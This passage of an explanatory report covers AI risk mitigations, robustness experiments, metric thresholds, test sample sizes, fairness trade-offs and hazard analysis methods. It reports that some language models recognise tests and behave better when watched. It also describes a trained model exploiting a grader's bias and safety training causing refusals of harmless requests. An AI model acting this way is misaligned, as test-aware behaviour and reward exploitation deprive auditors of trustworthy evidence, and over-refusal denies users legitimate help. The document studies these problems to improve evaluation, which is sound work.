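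The subcategories are also as broad as the vaguest entries on hazard lists. A method invented next year to constrain a model's behaviour will probably fit under "model safety engineering", but a developer can't use it today. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how many useful mitigations are missing. Saeri and colleagues chose well-known documents without a systematic search and left out mitigations for particular sectors. Two of the 13 documents, one each from the US and British governments, supplied 373 of the 831 entries.

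A mitigation's inclusion in the taxonomy doesn't show that it works. Saeri and colleagues recorded what the documents recommend, without evaluating effectiveness, cost or interactions. Four of the 13 documents don't connect their mitigations to risks, so a reader can't tell what their entries are supposed to achieve. Tests, which belong to the most common subcategory, lower a risk only if somebody acts on the results.

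### When a good mitigation fails or does harm

A mitigation can work well in one system and badly in another. A recruiter who rereads every rejection may catch many errors at a company that rejects 20 people a day, but will only skim at one that rejects 2,000. Read-only web access is a sensible limit for a system that summarises news, but it would stop a travel agent's system from booking anything. Later changes to a system can also weaken a mitigation. Gipiškis and colleagues note that a model can become more likely to produce harmful output after a company trains it further on harmless data. The provider's safety training, even if truthfully reported, may then protect the company's customers less than the company expects.

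Some mitigations also create new hazards, and Gipiškis and colleagues list several of these. Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Developers sometimes use one AI model to grade another's answers because people can't check them all, but the grader may give higher grades to longer answers or to its own. If developers train a new model on those grades, it may learn to exploit this bias. A mathematical guarantee that a model withstands small changes to its input can show attackers where the guarantee ends. A developer who adds a mitigation from a catalogue therefore has to look for hazards again, as the Siemens procedure requires.

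Other mitigations improve one quality but worsen another. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that systems optimised for accuracy tend to do worse on fairness and on robustness against attack. NIST said organisations may have to decide which of these to prioritise, depending on the system's type and use. A catalogue can describe this conflict, but no single order of priorities in it would suit both a hospital and a music service.

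### Training against one attack

Image recognition provides some of the clearest measurements of these problems. In adversarial training, developers create images designed to fool a model and train it to classify them correctly. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined whether this also protects a model against attacks its developers didn't foresee. They trained 48 models to recognise 100 kinds of object under eight types of attack, then tested each model on types that were absent from its training.

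Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the researchers compared each model with models trained against the very attack in the test:

score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under the attack) / (sum of the best accuracies achieved by training against that attack)

Each sum covers six strengths of the attack. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as if its developers had known the attack in advance. The table shows models trained against the most widely studied attack, which makes small changes to an image's pixels. The last column averages the scores for six other attacks, including image warping and simulated snow.

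| Strength of the training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against the attack used in training | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Strong | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Strongest | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training was a good trade-off. It lowered accuracy by less than three points and tripled the average score against attacks not used in training, although that score was still far below 100. Compared with moderate training, strong training improved the score against the attack used in training but made the model worse at everything else. A developer who tested only against that attack would have chosen strong training and missed the drop in protection against the others.

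Training against a different attack did somewhat better, averaging up to 50.7 against the six others. Kang and colleagues also found that training against more attacks at once did not easily improve the results. In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) point out that developers are unlikely to know every attack or distortion their system will face, which is also true of people who write catalogues.

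### Training against ordinary distortions

Noise, blur and bad weather affect most systems more often than attackers do. The usual mitigation is data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of images to the training data. Researchers exclude the exact distortions used in the test from training so that the test does not reward memorisation.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution isn't enough. In one experiment, they tested models on motion-blurred images. None of the models had trained on motion blur, but some had trained on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of an image. Those models did much better than the rest, apparently because the overlaid copies look blurred.

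The researchers then measured how similar the training changes were to the distortions in the test. For any alteration t, they recorded how much it changed a neural network's internal description of an image, averaged over many images. Call that average change f(t). The distance between a training method and a distortion is

distance = min ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where a runs over a large sample of the training method's alterations and c over examples of the distortion. They used the minimum because a model can learn from rare examples, so it may be enough for a small share of the training images to resemble the distortion. They calculated this distance for 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 distortions in a standard test, models trained on more similar images tended to make fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The measure worked poorly for changes in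 brightness.

If similarity explains the improvement, the improvement should shrink on distortions unlike the standard ones. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new distortions and picked the ten most different from the standard set. They adjusted their difficulty so that a model with ordinary training made about as many errors on both sets. The table gives results for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

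| Training | Errors on standard distortions | Errors on dissimilar distortions | Improvement over ordinary training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches of an image, while AugMix combines several common alterations. The two methods perform equally well on the standard distortions, but on dissimilar ones Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Even the best combination gave uneven results, cutting errors by 31 points on one new kind of noise but by little more than two on a pattern of dark sparkles.

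Difficulty alone doesn't explain the losses on the new distortions. The researchers checked this by testing five models whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation. Three did better on the new set and two did slightly worse.

A catalogue that recommends "data augmentation" would cover both Patch Gaussian and AugMix. To choose between them, a developer needs to know what each was tested on and whether those conditions resemble the system's own. The paint inspection team had this problem with its darkened photographs.

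### What has changed since

These older experiments used computer-generated distortions and image classifiers much less capable than current models. They show that protection can fail to carry over, but the figures don't predict how much protection a current system would lose.

Developers still rely on augmentation. *Suppress and Diversify*, an August 2026 paper on image robustness, calls it a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness. That is compatible with the 2021 results, in which every method that Mintun and colleagues tested beat ordinary training on both sets of distortions, though the size of the improvement varied.

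A newer and more general result applies to systems that respond to written prompts. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can be used to derive every mathematical truth. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends the theorem to guardrails, which are safeguards that let acceptable prompts through and block the rest. It shows that no set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. Blocking every prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because the system has to answer the acceptable ones.

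The result rules out a final catalogue of guardrails, but it doesn't establish how often a particular guardrail fails or how hard it is to bypass. A guardrail that stops nearly all attacks may still be well worth having. NIST (2026), Vassilev's employer, presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. By that reasoning, developers can use a catalogue to decide what to install first, but they need a way to learn about failures and revise their choices.

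### Standard protection for typical systems

Ordinary computer security shows how useful a fixed set of mitigations can be. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes IT-Grundschutz, a catalogue of security requirements for common components such as servers, networks and office software. The office has already analysed the usual threats to these components, so an organisation can identify the components it has, look up the matching modules and check whether it meets their requirements. If 200 small firms run similar mail servers, they can all use the office's analysis instead of each doing their own, usually with less expertise.

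The method itself requires an organisation to do its own risk analysis if a failure would cause unusually serious damage, if no module fits a component, or if the organisation uses a component in a way the catalogue wasn't written for.

These are good tests for an AI system as well, and the image experiments suggest adding a fourth, that somebody has shown the mitigations work under conditions like those the system will face. A widely sold product that reads printed invoices might pass all four, because many companies use it for the same narrow task on similar documents and an accountant can correct most errors. The hiring system probably fails the first test, because a wrongful rejection can do serious harm. The paint inspection system fails the fourth, because its combination of lamps and paints is used in only one factory.

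A catalogue can fix the mitigations for some parts of a system but not for others. For example, a company that uses an AI system to handle job applications can protect the server that stores them with standard passwords, backups and access rules, but it needs its own analysis for the trained model and the decisions people base on it. This division lets a small company focus its limited expertise on the parts that no general catalogue covers.

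### NIST's control overlays

NIST is similarly developing standard protections for AI systems. It is starting from its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a general catalogue of mitigations, or "controls", against threats ranging from hostile attacks to natural disasters. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to a particular kind of system. NIST has proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlays are optional, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

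The most detailed document so far is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued in January. One of its two example uses is software that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. The other is predicting when equipment will need maintenance. To build the overlay, NIST matches known attacks on AI to controls in the general catalogue, identifies which of those controls an organisation should already have in place, and adapts the selection to the use.

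The outline defines a typical system quite narrowly. NIST assumes that a security failure would have a "moderate" impact, and that the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and the standard controls for that level. A company without them can't start with the overlay. One control NIST adapts for AI is "least privilege", which gives each user and program only the access it needs. NIST extends it to models and to the automated steps that process their data.

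NIST plans to add explanations to all 11 of its example controls and to suggest a setting for one, but not to change what any of them requires. This suggests that much of conventional security also applies to AI, at least for predictive systems. The full overlay may need larger changes, since NIST says its list of controls is incomplete and has asked for proposals that go beyond the general catalogue.

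The overlays protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In the hiring example, they could help stop an outsider from stealing CVs or tampering with the model, but they aren't designed to detect whether it rejects too many qualified women. In NIST's example, the company also updates the model after interviews and hires. Someone the model wrongly rejects never gets an interview, so the update may never include evidence of the mistake. The company could make this problem worse with each update even if it applied every control correctly.

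The project is also behind schedule. NIST intended to publish a draft of the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. But the newest overlay document on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, was still the January outline when NIST updated the page in October. (The project's name changed that month because of an executive order that federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

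Meanwhile, the list of attacks behind the overlays is changing. The January outline uses the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025). In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. The overlay for predictive AI may need few changes, but NIST will have to account for the new attacks in the two overlays for agents.

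## When does a metric show that a goal has been met?

To find out whether its system rejects too many qualified women, the hiring company has to set a goal, choose a metric and a threshold, run a test, and reach a verdict. A mistake at any one of these steps can make the verdict wrong.

| Step | In the hiring example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Treat qualified women and men equally | It leaves out people who were ill for two years |
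| Metric | Difference between the rejection rates of qualified women and men | Recruiters misjudge who is qualified |
| Threshold | Two percentage points | Nobody can explain why it is two |
| Test | Applications the system has never seen | There are too few, or they differ from next year's |
| Verdict | The system meets the goal | The company relies on it after changing the system |

### Where a threshold comes from

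Suppose an assessor puts numbers on the Fraunhofer catalogue's translation example and requires a BLEU score of 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. BLEU is a common metric for machine translation. It runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the wording matches a human translation:

BLEU = 100 × b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the machine's translation that also appear in the human one, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. The factor b lowers the score if the machine's translation is shorter than the human one.

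Suppose the human translation is "The patient should not take this medicine with alcohol", and the machine leaves out "not". All eight words in the machine translation match the human version, as do six of its seven two-word sequences, four of its six three-word sequences and two of its five four-word sequences. With b at 0.88, the score is 61, far above the limit for medical letters. "Do not drink alcohol while on this medicine" would be a safe translation, but it scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the human version. People normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces the penalty for good paraphrases but also makes one dangerous sentence hard to detect among thousands of harmless ones.

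It makes sense to demand more of medical letters, but nothing in the formula justifies 45 over 40 or 60. DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a plan by two German standards bodies, treats target values for reliability as an open problem that requires knowledge of the field and application. The roadmap's first edition, *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), likewise says that a metric's suitability can depend heavily on the use.

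One way to justify a threshold is to compare scores with the judgments of people who know the work. La Cruz, in an article for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, did this with interpreting students. Their BLEU scores were above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as "very good". But La Cruz compared the scores with the assessors' pass and fail marks and found that a student needed 0.86 to pass, so a "very good" score could still be a fail. The 0.86 threshold wouldn't transfer to medical letters, so a hospital would have to repeat the comparison with its own letters and doctors.

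The hospital could also choose a metric that reflects the harm more closely. ISO 5060 guides people in sorting translation errors by type and assigning penalty points. A missing "not" could then carry a far larger penalty than a clumsy phrase, but somebody would still have to decide how much larger. Standards for measuring language systems are still in progress. In September, DIN (2026) published a draft on methods for evaluating their accuracy, nearly four years after the roadmap called for standard measurements of the correctness of large language models.

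### From three percentages to one grade

An auditor may also have to decide how bad a measured value is. Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate this step with the GPT-4 benchmark results on leaked email addresses.

| Example leaks shown to the model | Addresses disclosed | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

In the Eticas method, each test condition is a "probe", and the auditor uses fixed bands to convert each result into a severity. The highest severity determines the grade, from A to E. Here the highest is 5, so the model gets an E. The auditor also records whether the problem is isolated or widespread. Two of the three results have a severity of 3 or more, so Eticas calls the pattern "systemic".

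Reporting only the average of the three rates, 45%, would hide the most useful finding, that the model refuses a plain request but complies after a little prompting. A model that leaked 45% of the addresses under every condition would have the same average but would be much worse for ordinary users. The average also depends on how many easy tests the auditor includes. Adding seven conditions in which the model disclosed nothing would lower it to 13.5% without any change in the model.

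If the grade is based on the peak, adding a harder test can only leave it unchanged or make it worse, so two systems' grades are comparable only if the auditors used equally demanding tests. The peak also doesn't reflect how often each condition occurs in practice. That is reasonable for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the condition that works best. For accidental leaks, an average weighted by how people use the system would be a better guide to the risk.

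The auditor sets the severity bands by judgment. For disclosure, severity 5 starts at a rate of 60%. For personal data that the model memorised in training, it starts at 30%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that memorisation is worse because the user didn't enter the data and doesn't know about the exposure. That explains why the second threshold should be lower, but not why it should be 30% rather than 10%. If severity 5 for disclosure had started at 90%, the same 84% rate would have fallen below it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that in regulated settings a single leak may deserve a higher severity whatever the rate.

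Galdon Clavell and colleagues call these bands a "first-pass calibration" that they expect to refine. The overall privacy grade of E rests on this one kind of leak, because they assessed no other part of privacy. Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its other bands confidential, so outsiders can dispute the 60% limit but not most of the others. A client who gets a D for another risk may have to trust that Eticas chose sensible thresholds.

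### How many tests are enough

A result of 0% may only mean that the testers didn't try often enough. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, deal with this problem using statistics. Their paper presents an audit method from the certification company TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, which auditors have already used on AI systems in production. They make three demands:

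- a precise statistical definition of the domain in which the system will work
- minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk
- a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain

Suppose the hospital wants fewer than one translated letter in 1,000 to contain an error that could harm a patient. It defines the domain as discharge letters from its own wards, translated from German into English. It then draws letters at random, and bilingual doctors check the translations. If the true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance of finding none in n independent letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants this chance to be at most 5% when p is 1 in 1,000:

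0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 letters with no dangerous errors, which would take the doctors 250 hours to check at five minutes a letter. The number of letters required is roughly three divided by the maximum allowed failure rate, so a limit of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000. Because the number grows as the limit gets stricter, testing alone can rarely support claims about very rare disasters.

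The 95% confidence means that a system that makes a dangerous error in at least one letter in 1,000 would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A system that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good such systems usually are.

A good system can also fail the test. If it makes a dangerous error in one letter out of 10,000, it has about a 26% chance of making at least one in the test and failing. The hospital can reduce this risk by using a larger test that permits some errors. About 4,700 letters with one error, or 6,300 with two, support the same claim. But the hospital has to choose the size of the test and the permitted number of errors in advance. If it starts with 3,000 letters and adds more whenever it finds an error, a bad system gets extra chances to pass.

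The same reasoning weakens one of the results from the car factory. At 80% brightness, the paint inspection system flagged 58 of 60 defective bodies. That is 97%, above the 95% threshold, but it only supports a detection rate of at least about 90%, with 95% confidence. Even flagging all 60 would only just have supported a rate of 95%.

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand letters about the same 50 patients would repeat many of the same drugs and diagnoses, so they would contain much less information than letters about 3,000 patients. Brightened and darkened copies of one photograph of a car body have the same problem.

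### When the inputs change

Schweighofer and colleagues define a model's risk as its average loss over the distribution of the data. If every dangerous error counts as one and every other result as zero, this is the failure rate:

failure rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here each w is the share of one kind of input, and each r is the failure rate on that kind. A random sample estimates the total correctly only if future inputs arrive in the same proportions and the system fails on each kind as often as before.

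Suppose 99% of the hospital's letters are routine, with dangerous errors in 0.05% of them. The other 1% come from the transplant ward, where complicated drug schedules lead to dangerous errors in 4% of letters. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 4% ≈ 0.09%, just under the limit. The hospital then expands its transplant programme, and the ward's share rises to 10%. The overall rate becomes 0.90 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 4% ≈ 0.45%, more than four times the limit. The original test was correct, but its result no longer applies, even though nobody has changed the translation system.

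A completely new kind of input is worse because the test contains no information about it. DIN and DKE cite two prominent collections of street images for driverless cars that did not yet include e-scooters. A developer could draw any number of random test images from them and still learn nothing about whether the car recognises a person on an e-scooter.

The roadmap's first edition distinguishes this kind of change in the surroundings from a change in a model that keeps learning during use. Either can invalidate an earlier test result. The edition proposes testing each update, monitoring suitable indicators continuously, and having a person supervise the system. The hospital could easily monitor the share of letters from each ward, because counting letters doesn't require checking their translations. This would have revealed the growth of the transplant ward, but not a new drug whose name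 the system mistranslates. Schweighofer and colleagues list poorly defined domains and a lack of controls for such changes among the common problems they found in audits.

### Metrics that miss the concept

Even a large, well-drawn sample can't show that a goal has been met if the metric measures the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the quality it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a quality such as personality directly.

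In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks for language models meet this standard. From 46,114 papers at leading conferences, they selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded each paper's definition of the quality being measured, its tasks and metrics, and its claims.

Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 78% defined the quality they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

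A benchmark's tasks can make its scores misleading. Maths exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such an exam wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say language models struggle with. A benchmark may also require answers in a special format, so that a model loses points for formatting when the researchers wanted to test its reasoning.

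The review has limits. Two experts who separately read a sample of the papers agreed only moderately. The newest papers date from 2024, and most of the benchmarks weren't written for audits. But an auditor who uses a published benchmark as a metric also takes on its weaknesses.

A goal for a particular system can be easier to measure than a general quality. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the quality precisely and measuring its parts separately. "Rejects qualified women no more often than qualified men" is much clearer than "fair", but a metric for it can still fail to show whether the goal has been met, because it depends on recruiters to identify the qualified applicants.

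Suppose 100 women and 100 men are qualified. The recruiters recognise all the men but only 80 of the women, because they undervalue experience that women more often have. The system has learned the same bias. It rejects ten of the men, eight of the 80 women, and all 20 of the women the recruiters overlooked. The measured rejection rate is 10% for both groups, so the system passes, but the true rate for women is 28%. Testing on more applications wouldn't reveal the problem, but the company might find it by checking how previously rejected applicants performed in similar jobs elsewhere.

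Sample size also matters for the fairness threshold. If the company tests 200 qualified women and 200 qualified men, and the system rejects about 10% of each group, the measured difference has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the measured gap is one point, the true gap could easily be five. To reduce the margin to two points, the company would need about 1,700 people in each group.

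### Fairness metrics that conflict

No single number captures fairness, even with perfect information about who is qualified. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. In both groups, the system selects 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 450 of 500 | 270 of 300 |
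| Unqualified applicants selected | 50 of 500 | 70 of 700 |
| Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 34% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 90% | 79% |

The system is perfectly fair by the company's metric, because it rejects 10% of the qualified applicants in each group. But women's selection rate is only 68% of men's, a poor result on the ratio used in New York's bias audits. A recruiter who meets the selected candidates will also find that a larger share of the women than of the men are unqualified, which could feed the prejudice the company wants to avoid.

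Better engineering can't remove the conflict entirely. If q is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, T the share of qualified applicants selected, and F the share of unqualified applicants selected, then:

selection rate = qT + (1 − q)F

share of those selected who are qualified = qT / (qT + (1 − q)F)

When q differs between the groups but T and F are the same, the groups' selection rates can match only if T equals F, which means the system does no better than a lottery. The share of qualified people among those selected can match only if F is zero, which means the system never selects an unqualified applicant. A real hiring system does better than a lottery but still selects some unqualified applicants, so the company has to give up at least one kind of equality.

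This only means that somebody has to choose between fairness metrics, as the Fraunhofer procedure requires, although some critics take it as a reason to distrust the metrics altogether. The hiring company can defend its choice by arguing that a qualified person should have the same chance whatever their sex. A critic might answer that the pool contains fewer qualified women because of earlier discrimination, and that the company should help to correct this. No test can settle that argument, but the company can report the other measures alongside its own and call its result "equal rejection rates for qualified applicants" instead of "fair".

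### Optimising for the score

Once a system has to meet a metric to pass, developers have a reason to improve the score by any means available. The hiring company could close a gap between women and men by rejecting more of the qualified men, which would improve the metric without benefiting any woman. To prevent this, an assessor can also limit the rejection rate in each group, just as the car factory limited false alarms.

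Repeated attempts are harder to notice. A translation system with exactly one dangerous error per 1,000 letters has a 5% chance of passing the hospital's test. If the developer submits 14 slightly different versions, each no better than the first, and the hospital tests each one on fresh letters, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The developer may honestly believe that the version that passed is an improvement. An auditor therefore needs to know how many versions failed, and should test the version that passed again.

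Reusing the same letters would be worse, because the developer could fix the errors the doctors had found and leave similar ones in place. A model's training data may also include the test questions. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes this more likely. Schweighofer and colleagues also found leaks between training and test data in their audits.

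The best defence against memorised answers is for the auditor to draw new test cases from the domain and keep them secret until the developer has finished. This does not help if the metric is badly chosen. A developer who trains a system to match human wording could raise its BLEU score on new letters without making it any less likely to drop the word "not".

### Systems that recognise a test

Fresh test cases are also not enough if the system can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the laboratory emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. The measurements were accurate, but they didn't apply to cars on the road. Language models can behave differently in tests even if nobody programmed them to. Some have written in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test, and clues such as invented names or an oddly convenient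 opportunity to misbehave can reveal the test.

The statistical argument assumes that the system treats test cases like real ones, which may be false if the system can recognise tests. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognises 80% of them as tests and takes special care with those. Only the other 600 are evidence of its normal behaviour. With 95% confidence, 600 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in 200, whereas 3,000 would support a rate below one in 1,000. The auditor usually can't tell which 600 trials the model failed to recognise, and those trials may be unlike the cases that matter most.

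Test recognition matters less for some systems than for others. A paint inspection network has no obvious way to tell a test photograph from an ordinary one, and its training doesn't reward telling them apart. Auditors testing a language model that acts as an agent can build tests from records of real tasks, remove obvious clues, and look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, though the model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

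Auditors can also compare the test with later results. If the hospital's system makes fewer than one dangerous error per 1,000 letters, doctors who check 10,000 letters from normal use should find fewer than ten errors on average. If they find 30, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The letters may have changed since the test, the test may have been flawed, or the system may have behaved better while the auditors were watching.

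## Which approach finds more hazards during development?

A metric can only detect the kind of failure that somebody thought to measure, so developers first need a good way to search for hazards. When researchers in other fields compared several search methods on the same system, the methods usually found similar numbers of hazards, but often different ones. The evidence is indirect because very few comparisons concern AI, and no published study appears to have given one team a hazard list and another a set of goals, then counted the hazards each found in the same AI system.

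### Four ways to search

A checklist review usually needs the least time and skill, but nothing prompts the assessor to look beyond the list.

The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a group discussion among people who know the system. A facilitator takes them through the system step by step and uses a short set of prompts to ask what would happen if something went differently from normal. For the CV-screening system, one question might be "What if the applicant sends a scanned image instead of text?"

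In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides a system or process into parts and asks how each could fail, why, and with what effect. The team then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to set priorities. If the screening system treats two years of illness as a lack of experience, the team might score this failure 7, 5 and 8 out of 10, which gives 280 out of a possible 1,000.

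System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to be prevented, such as a qualified applicant losing a fair chance at a job. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system, including the people around it. For each command or decision, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration, and then look for causes. For example, a recruiter might overturn a rejection only after the job has gone to someone else. STPA is the closest of the four methods to goal-based assessment, because each loss to be prevented can be restated as a goal.

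### Two workshops at a clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with a health care version of FMEA. It studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, with the same mix of jobs, held separate workshops on the same day. The groups had the same facilitators and the same description of the service's tasks. The SWIFT workshop took two hours and the FMEA workshop took six, including lunch.

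| | SWIFT group | FMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Missed by the other group | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of shared risks differ slightly because one group sometimes split a risk that the other listed as a whole.

The groups also disagreed about serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. The SWIFT group had found none of these in full and only five in part. The risks it missed included patients leaving without understanding a new dose and staff losing track of patients who don't attend. The FMEA group had found two of the SWIFT group's top three concerns but had not rated them as high risks.

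Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture to estimate that there were about 190 risks in total. Together the groups had found roughly 110, so by this estimate they missed about 80.

Investigations of past incidents at the service had pointed to poor communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both workshops largely missed it. Neither group mentioned the safe handling of needles or the possibility of a mismatch between a patient's paper and electronic records. Potts and colleagues attribute these omissions largely to the task description, which covered only work under the service's direct control. Similarly, an AI team that describes only its trained model could overlook the recruiter who acts on the results.

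The low overlap may have been due as much to the people as to the methods. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and had few risks in common. A second group using the same method might therefore add as many hazards as a second method would.

### Two analyses of a car

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, examined a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't respond. One analyst used FMEA and another used STPA, and they took about the same time. The FMEA analyst found 21 hazards and the STPA analyst found 22. In the paper's item-by-item comparison, 13 of the FMEA hazards correspond to 11 of the STPA hazards. That leaves eight that only FMEA found and 11 that only STPA found. (The paper's text gives the second number as nine,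 apparently because it subtracts 13 from 22.)

The differences between the two hazard lists matter more than their lengths. Only the STPA analyst listed a false signal making the car brake for no reason, while only the FMEA analyst listed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk score in that analysis.

The FMEA analyst was also the only one to consider an attacker imitating a sensor. That hazard had the maximum severity of 5, but a likelihood of 1 and a detection score of 3, so its total was only 15 out of 125. A team that worked down the list by score would reach it late and might neglect it, even though it could cause a crash.

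STPA identified more detailed causes, such as a correct signal that arrives too late. Several earlier studies had favoured STPA more strongly, but Sulaman and colleagues note that people who helped develop it had carried out those comparisons.

Neither analyst found a hazard that the researchers classed as human error. The researchers suggest that the system involves little human input. But a driver has to respond to the warnings and can interrupt the automatic braking, so both analysts probably missed something.

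Both studies are small, and their figures could easily have been different with other participants. They still give a team good reason not to treat one analysis as complete. Many teams stop after one. Of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used a single method.

### The comparison on an AI system

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text. The researchers analysed three stages separately, counting failure modes (the ways a step can fail) for FMEA and unsafe commands or decisions for STPA.

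| Stage | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence and matter little. The two columns count different things, and the researchers did not try to make every list exhaustive. The same person also led both analyses, so ideas from one could carry over to the other.

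With both methods, the researchers noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished software could serve artists from those groups badly. STPA also led the researchers to problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethical requirements might not tell the engineers what to filter until it was too late to build the filter. A list of data hazards could easily include a bad filter but is less likely to include a late message.

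Rismani and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They compared their results with published research and believed some of the hazards were new, but they did not compare the results with a checklist review or later incidents. The study therefore supports using these methods on AI but does not show that either is better than a good list.

### STPA on frontier models

More recent work applies STPA to other AI systems but doesn't provide a better comparison. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), for instance, develops a version of STPA for AI from three cases: a linear model in an early warning system, an automated insulin system and an image generator.

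In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. That is plausible, since STPA makes the analyst consider every command in turn, but no second team analysed the same agent without STPA for comparison.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at a fictional AI company. STPA exposed delays that could make an intervention too late, another method exposed responsibilities that companies' public documents assign to nobody, and the third showed how safeguards could weaken through ordinary use. The researchers expect that other analysts would identify different hazards from the same documents, much as the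 groups at the clinic did.

They also used a language model to suggest how each unsafe command might come about, and a second instance to group the suggestions. They warn that this can skew what the analysts consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage. Mylius is more optimistic and expects a systematic method to let language models do more of the analysis, which would reduce the work for human experts. These views are compatible, because a model can quickly fill in hundreds of combinations that a person would find tedious, but an expert still has to judge whether the suggestions make sense and what is missing. Two teams that use the same model may also miss the same hazards, as they would with a shared checklist.

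### What developers say they need

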